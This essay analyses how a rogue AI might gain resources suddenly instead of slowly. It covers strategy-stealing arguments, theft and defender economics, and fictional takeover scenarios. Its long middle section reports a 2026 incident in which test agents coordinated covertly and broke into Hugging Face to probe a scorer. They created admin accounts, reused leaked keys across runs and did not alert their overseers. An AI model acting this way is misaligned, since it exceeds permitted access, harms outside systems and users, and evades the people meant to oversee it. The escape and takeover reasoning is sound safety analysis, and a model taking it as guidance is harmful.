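| Chance of winning each step | Reaches 50% in small steps | Reaches 50% in one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 49% | 0.6% | 1.96% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 51% | 4.5% | 2.04% |
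| 55% | 18% | 2.2% |

A small edge adds up over hundreds of steps but hardly matters in a single attempt. So a majority that would almost certainly win a slow contest loses most of its protection if the AI can jump. Even then, the AI's chance of winning exceeds 2% only if the game favours it.

The bound is also higher if the threshold is lower. If 5% of the world's resources were enough to make the AI unstoppable, a fair game would give it up to a 20% chance of getting there. The bound covers only the resources the AI starts with. If developers accidentally release new unaligned AIs with another 1% every year, each release raises the bound by 2 percentage points at the original threshold.

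### Having little to lose

In a fair game, a foothold worth $10,000 would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of ever reaching $1 billion. In the earlier model of a single foothold, the chance was 1.1% a year. The attacker has an enormous edge in that model because its attempts use up none of its resources and their average gain is huge.

Real attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources tries to seize another 10%, and loses everything if it fails. It breaks even if it succeeds one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. An AI with $10,000 that tries to steal $1 billion breaks even at about one success in 100,000, even if every failure destroys it. Confiscation can deter or cripple a large opponent, but a tiny one has almost nothing to lose except the chance to try again.

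This is probably the small attacker's greatest advantage. It is weaker for an AI that already holds 1% of the world's resources, which is the case Christiano discusses.

### A majority that will not steal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic than Christiano. He argues that out-of-control AIs would have advantages over well-behaved ones because they could steal, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. They also would not have to coordinate many humans with different beliefs and goals. In a poll attached to Christiano's essay, Byrnes gave a 20% chance that the strategy-stealing assumption is close enough to the truth to rely on. The median answer from the 23 readers who responded was 28%, though they were self-selected and may not represent researchers in general.

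Theft breaks the symmetry in Taylor's proof if only the AI is willing to steal. If 99 human groups and one equally capable AI all robbed one another, the human groups would carry out 99% of the successful thefts, but if the humans refuse to steal, the AI carries out all of them. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) lists this as one way strategy-stealing can fail, since one side may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when the other is not.

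The law also restricts defence. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a defensive AI's owners are legally responsible for what it does. A private security AI could protect its clients' systems but might have few legal options outside them. A police AI could act only after a crime, and only on its own state's territory.

However, a lawful majority can take resources back without stealing, through court-ordered seizures and frozen accounts. Otto and SammyDMartin add that defenders may have public credibility, help from the authorities, and legal access to money, staff and communication channels.

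Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 1% chance each year of stealing another 5% of the world's resources, and nobody ever takes anything back. Its expected share rises by 0.05 percentage points a year, to 1.5% after ten years. Because its share never falls, its chance of reaching half within those ten years is at most twice its expected final share, or 3%.

Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance each year of finding the AI and seizing everything it holds. While it holds 1% of resources, its expected loss is 0.05 points a year, which equals its expected gain from theft. After a successful theft it holds 6%, and its expected loss rises to 0.3 points a year, more than it expects to gain. Modest enforcement can cancel the advantage of theft for an AI of this size, provided that no single theft takes it past the threshold before defenders can respond.

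### Many targets and a hidden opponent

An attacker needs only one weak point. If each of a hundred targets has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Otto and SammyDMartin make a stronger claim, which they call the single domain theorem, that if the attacker can win in one area that is sufficient for takeover, such as biological weapons, strong defences elsewhere do not help.

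If only five of the hundred targets hold enough to take the AI past the threshold, the chance that one of them fails is about 5%, and defenders can concentrate on those five. But they may have overlooked a sixth, and focusing on the five would leave everyone else exposed to smaller thefts. *The dual-use gap* argues that rich institutions can afford specialists and the best models, while a small company or a lone software maintainer cannot. Attackers can reuse one method on many weak targets, but a defence has to work in each target's environment.

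The majority could find and fix the flaws first. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* describes the case for giving security professionals the best AI tools for this purpose. The majority has 99% of the world's resources, but it has other uses for them, so its advantage depends on how much it spends on the search. Suppose each side's chance of finding a flaw first is proportional to its spending. If the AI spends all of its 1%, the majority must spend about 1% of its own resources to find half of the flaws first, and about 9% to find nine in ten. It must also install the fixes.

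*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that defensive AI needs at least all the capabilities that could make offensive AI an existential threat. If so, the side with most of the resources has to build systems that would be just as dangerous if they turned against it. The thesis seems too strong for some kinds of defence, because someone can prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain type without being able to exploit such a flaw.

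A hidden attacker can also choose when to attack. Suppose an attack normally has a 1% chance of success, but a 20% chance on the one day in a hundred when key staff are away. An attack on a random day succeeds about 1.2% of the time, while an attacker who waits for the right day has a 20% chance. The majority can't copy this strategy against an enemy it doesn't know about, and if the attack is decisive, the majority can't copy it afterwards either.

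Max Ra, a reader of Byrnes's work, objected that people would be very hostile to AIs that nobody had verified to be good, or that turned out to lie, cheat and steal. Byrnes agreed that reliable verification would make him much more optimistic, but he thinks it may be very hard or impossible. A capable AI with bad aims could behave well until it was able to seize control. Correcting its early misbehaviour might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

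Good behaviour would still limit the AI, because it could not steal while it waited and would have to grow by lawful means that the majority can copy. Its edge would then come from one well-prepared attempt, which would have to succeed before anyone could respond.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, worried that humans might not notice or understand a superhuman strategy. Christiano answered that the majority's AI could use the same procedure the opponent had used to find its strategy, so it would not need to watch the opponent and imitate it. Wei Dai compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where knowing that the opponent is gaining better positions does not help unless one hands every decision to an equally strong AI. Christiano's answer works only if people have an AI they can trust with those decisions, and he considers failure to align AI the most important way strategy-stealing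 could fail.

### Different priorities

Humans also want to live well now, whereas an AI might devote everything to future influence. In Christiano's example, humans spend only a tenth of their resources on the long term. An AI that held 1% of all resources and spent all of it on the long term would then account for about 9% of long-term spending. If its share of influence rose to match, and the game were fair from then on, the 2% bound would become 18%. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that the majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savings.

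A minority can also gain an advantage through destruction. Lukas Finnveden noted in reply that Taylor's theorem assumes a zero-sum contest, and the real world is not zero-sum. An AI with 1% of all resources could nearly double its share by destroying half of what everyone else has. The majority would not want to do the same, because it values what would be destroyed. Christiano gives the related example of a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. A single compromise that gave an AI the means to make such a threat, such as control of a dangerous pathogen, could increase its power without adding much to its resources.

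He thinks this kind of bargaining could be a serious problem. But the AI would also have weaknesses, since it would depend on electricity, working machines and, at first, probably people to maintain them. A threat is less believable if carrying it out would also destroy the AI.

### Can the majority act together?

A majority can do more than copy its opponents. Taylor also proves that in some games a bare majority can take almost everything. For example, suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will nearly always shut everyone else out. Christiano similarly writes that in the real world a large coalition can "simply stop a minority from doing something bad".

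But the number game depends on secrecy, and Taylor notes that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Members of a majority also have reasons to leave the work to others. Finnveden pointed out that small groups gain as much from shared protection as large ones but have less incentive to contribute to it. The same company may also help after one theft and not another, as Circle did with the Binance and Drift thefts.

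Carlsmith separates conflicts that cooperation can solve from those it cannot. Two sides in an arms race would both prefer to spend less, so they have a reason to agree. But if some AIs were like locusts and wanted only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible, they might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and there would be no bargain to offer them. A reader replied that defence probably has the advantage in space (perhaps an 80% chance), so others could still hold their territory. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be that confident.

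His remedy is to stop such agents from arising or becoming strong enough to compete. He warns that this could require frightening amounts of central control, and that the people in charge might use it to suppress harmless rivals or stop society from changing. Containing a small hostile AI early would require less central control than policing a strong one, but the defenders would have to find it first.

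Rohin Shah, who also replied to Christiano, agreed that humans would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, because he worried most about scenarios in which people deploy AI without solving alignment. In those scenarios, much of the humans' 99% would consist of AI systems that might not be aligned with them. If many of these systems were copies of one model with a hidden flaw, an attacker who could exploit it might turn a large part of the 99% against the rest in a single step.

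## Have AI agents made jumps of this kind?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Within about three days of finding a way to communicate, they had administrator-level access there, but as far as anyone knows they kept nothing of lasting use. A few months earlier, thieves gained more by stealing a single key from METR, which got them about $600,000 worth of computing.

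### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack one program and prove its success by submitting a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure their full ability.

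ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of its programs in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Late on July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a note where other agents could find it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI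 safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

The group grew quickly without stealing any machines. It doubled about every half hour at first, reaching 53 members after three hours, but had only 76 after six. Many later members came from new batches of agents that OpenAI itself launched on July 10 and 11.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had found each flag. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked, not to get money or computers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were found, so the flags they already had would have earned full marks, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

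### From a hijacked program to Hugging Face's servers

On July 9 the agents took control of a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing service. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early on July 11 the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's handling of datasets to read files on its servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there.

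According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level or similarly deep access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

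*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days.

The agents used little of what they could reach. According to the same timeline, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. They also altered a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody merged or released it. A malicious change in released software could have reached Hugging Face's users, as the Orion update reached SolarWinds' customers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and a check found its published software clean.

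On July 19, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and reached credentials for some of its cloud services. They started from secret keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

### Was it a resource jump?

The agents' reach jumped, but their usable gain was small because they exploited only a tiny share of that reach and lost nearly all their access within days.

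The attack on Hugging Face probably used more computing power than it gained. The agents could use at most 41 servers for about 45 hours. At $2 per server-hour, probably an overestimate for machines that process datasets, that time was worth less than $4,000. If each of the 700 attacking agents used more than about $5 of OpenAI's computing, the attack cost more than the server time was worth. Each agent almost certainly used far more, since most of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Measured in computing power, the leverage ratio was therefore well below 1.

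The theft of credentials and source code was not a resource jump by the definition used for the other cases. The agents wanted information about a scorer that was not there. An attacker who wanted to sell the stolen material or plant a backdoor could have gained much more from it, and might have turned the same access into a resource jump.

Compounding requires gains that outlive the agent that made them. The agents' gains did not last, with the partial exception of the keys that the July 19 agents found. Earlier agents had obtained those keys by July 13, so some access to OpenAI's systems survived for about six days and passed from one set of agents to another.

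### How it ended

Luck played a large part in stopping the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, while the attack was going well, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

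OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until July 20, a day after an alert about the activity on its research computers. Within hours, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By July 25 the company had stopped all use of the research model. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

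An earlier clean-up had failed. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage by rebuilding the service the agents used, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and the new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. OpenAI had trained the research model during the months when agents were exchanging messages, so the model had probably learned the habit in training. In the model of footholds, the agents correspond to an actor that replaces lost footholds almost immediately. Locking away the research model was the first measure that could stop the replacement.

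A human conspiracy of this size would probably have leaked. If each of 1,200 members had a one in a thousand chance of telling the authorities, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 70%. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the agents even considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, so their silence doesn't count as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. This also matters for containment, because a group of copies can grow without becoming much more likely to include an informer. Some agents did object, and OpenAI quotes a few that called the attack unethical and left.

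Similar behaviour should be rarer in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and tools that ChatGPT uses, its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons, although running 100 times as many agents would cancel out a 100-fold reduction. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring system to these tests, and it says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

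### Living on the developer's computers

METR's *Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a different way for AI agents to grow, through gradual compounding. In this scenario, agents operate outside any company's control, make money illegally, and use it to acquire computers that run more copies.

The agents in the July incident had no income and did not need any, because OpenAI paid for their computing and kept starting new agents. An AI that stays on its developer's computers can avoid most of the obstacles in METR's threat model, such as identity checks and the search for suitable machines, but it depends on the developer not noticing.

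METR concluded that in early 2026, agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but it did not expect one to survive a serious investigation. The July incident mostly fits that conclusion, since OpenAI took about a day to begin shutting the agents out once it understood what was happening.

But OpenAI had already investigated twice. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The July 5 investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and OpenAI fixed that weakness and resumed testing two days later. An investigation ends a rogue deployment only if the investigators recognise it as one, so c in the growth equation can stay close to zero for weeks after the first alert.

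### Steady growth and sudden seizure in fiction

Published escape scenarios differ on how a rogue AI would get its resources. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* assumes steady growth, with a net doubling every six or seven weeks. In *AI and Leviathan*, weak AIs spread across the internet as malware, but governments and companies have time to adapt, and the rogue AIs remain a minor part of the scenario.

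In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy buys computing power with the proceeds of a cryptocurrency scheme. It then uses one bug in Linux to take over a billion devices, and humanity is gone within a month. At the growth rate in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, going from a thousand devices to a billion would take about two and a half years.

A billion devices is also far beyond anything on record. The faulty CrowdStrike update reached less than a hundredth as many. A single Linux bug would have to work on a huge variety of devices, and the PHP flaws showed that differences in settings can greatly limit where a bug can be exploited.

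*How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* is closer to what happened at OpenAI. Its AI, U3, has copies on the internet but improves mostly on the computers of the company that built it. The sudden step comes at the end, when U3 releases engineered diseases in 30 cities. Someone measuring the resources of the escaped copies would have missed both the growth and the attack.

In these stories, the time people have to respond depends heavily on which path the AI takes. They have months or years in the steady stories, while in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* the escaped AI is making demands of the US president within days. The stories are not evidence about which path is likely, since writers choose events that make a plot work.

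### Stolen keys are stolen computing power

A thief has to launder and convert stolen cryptocurrency before using it to pay for computers. A stolen API key requires neither step. The key is a password that lets a program use an AI company's models, and the company bills the key's owner.

In March 2026 a METR researcher accidentally left a tool for managing AI agents open to the internet. METR thinks the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for words associated with AI (METR, 2026). The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, which it revealed. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR had received the credits for free, so there was no bill to notice, and heavy use was not unusual because its own tests often need large amounts of computing.

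At $2 an hour each, $600,000 would rent about 600 machines around the clock for three weeks. For an actor with $10,000, gaining that sum would multiply its funds by about 60, or almost six doublings. This was a resource jump unless the attacker had spent a great deal on the search.

An API key can be worth far more than its owner normally spends. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI models. In February, someone with its key ran up a bill of $82,314 in about two days, more than 450 times the usual monthly bill. Someone with a key can spend as much as the provider allows the account to spend, so a spending limit works like a cap on withdrawals from an exchange. A limit of ten times the company's normal monthly bill would have held the loss to $1,800. METR has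 since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

Computing power of this kind can also be cut off. A thief can leave bitcoin in a wallet for years, but a stolen API key stops working once its owner cancels it, so the thief has to turn the computing into something more durable before then.

Nothing suggests that an AI agent stole either key for its own use. A key could be especially valuable to a rogue AI, though, if a company sells access to the AI's own model, because the AI could use the key to run more copies of itself without moving the model. The company could see what those copies were doing and cut them off, so a stolen key would be more useful for getting started than for operating long term.

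### More attempts or larger gains?

AI could make resource jumps more common by increasing the number of attempts, the share that succeed or the size of each gain. In the earlier model with a tail exponent of 0.74, ten times as many successes make the yearly chance of crossing the threshold about ten times as high, as long as that chance is small. Making every gain ten times as large multiplies the chance by only 5.5.

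Most of the evidence so far concerns attempts. In May 2026 a second group of attackers made heavy use of AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as METR launched them and sent staff deceptive messages. METR found no sign that they obtained any private data. Without AI, the attackers might not have thought an organisation of METR's size was worth so much effort.

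After the July intrusion, Hugging Face wrote that AI-driven tools lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign with many stages. Axios reports that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, have warned in an open letter that there is limited time to prepare for far more widespread and sophisticated attacks. Cheaper campaigns mean more attempts, but not necessarily a larger gain from each success. Lower costs can also make a method that works once in a thousand tries worthwhile for a small actor, who could afford a thousand tries at $1 each but not at $1,000 each.

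AI makes defenders faster too. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the July intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours, a job the company would have expected to take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

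The share of attempts that succeed may also be rising. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, but let selected organisations use it to secure their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, helps only if those organisations fix their flaws before attackers have similar models. In July, OpenAI's agents used two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset handling in a single day. OpenAI expects many other developers to have similarly capable models soon, including open ones. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but each unfixed flaw gives anyone with a similar model an opportunity to attack.

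AI might also make gains larger, for example by breaking cryptography. Much of the internet relies on a few algorithms that are safe only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly, and an AI might find a fast way to solve one of them.

A weakness in widely used cryptography could matter more than a flaw in any one company's systems. Otherwise unrelated banks, governments and software makers may rely on the same algorithm, so one discovery could expose all of them. The attacker's potential gain would depend on which algorithm was weak and how much computing each attack took.

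An AI could also look for such a weakness mathematically, without touching anyone else's computers, so defenders might have nothing to detect until the weakness was first used. By contrast, the XZ attackers had to deal with a maintainer for two years, and the Bybit thieves had to trick a developer. If one company's model could find the weakness, other companies with similar models could probably find it too, perhaps before most of the internet had moved to a safer algorithm.
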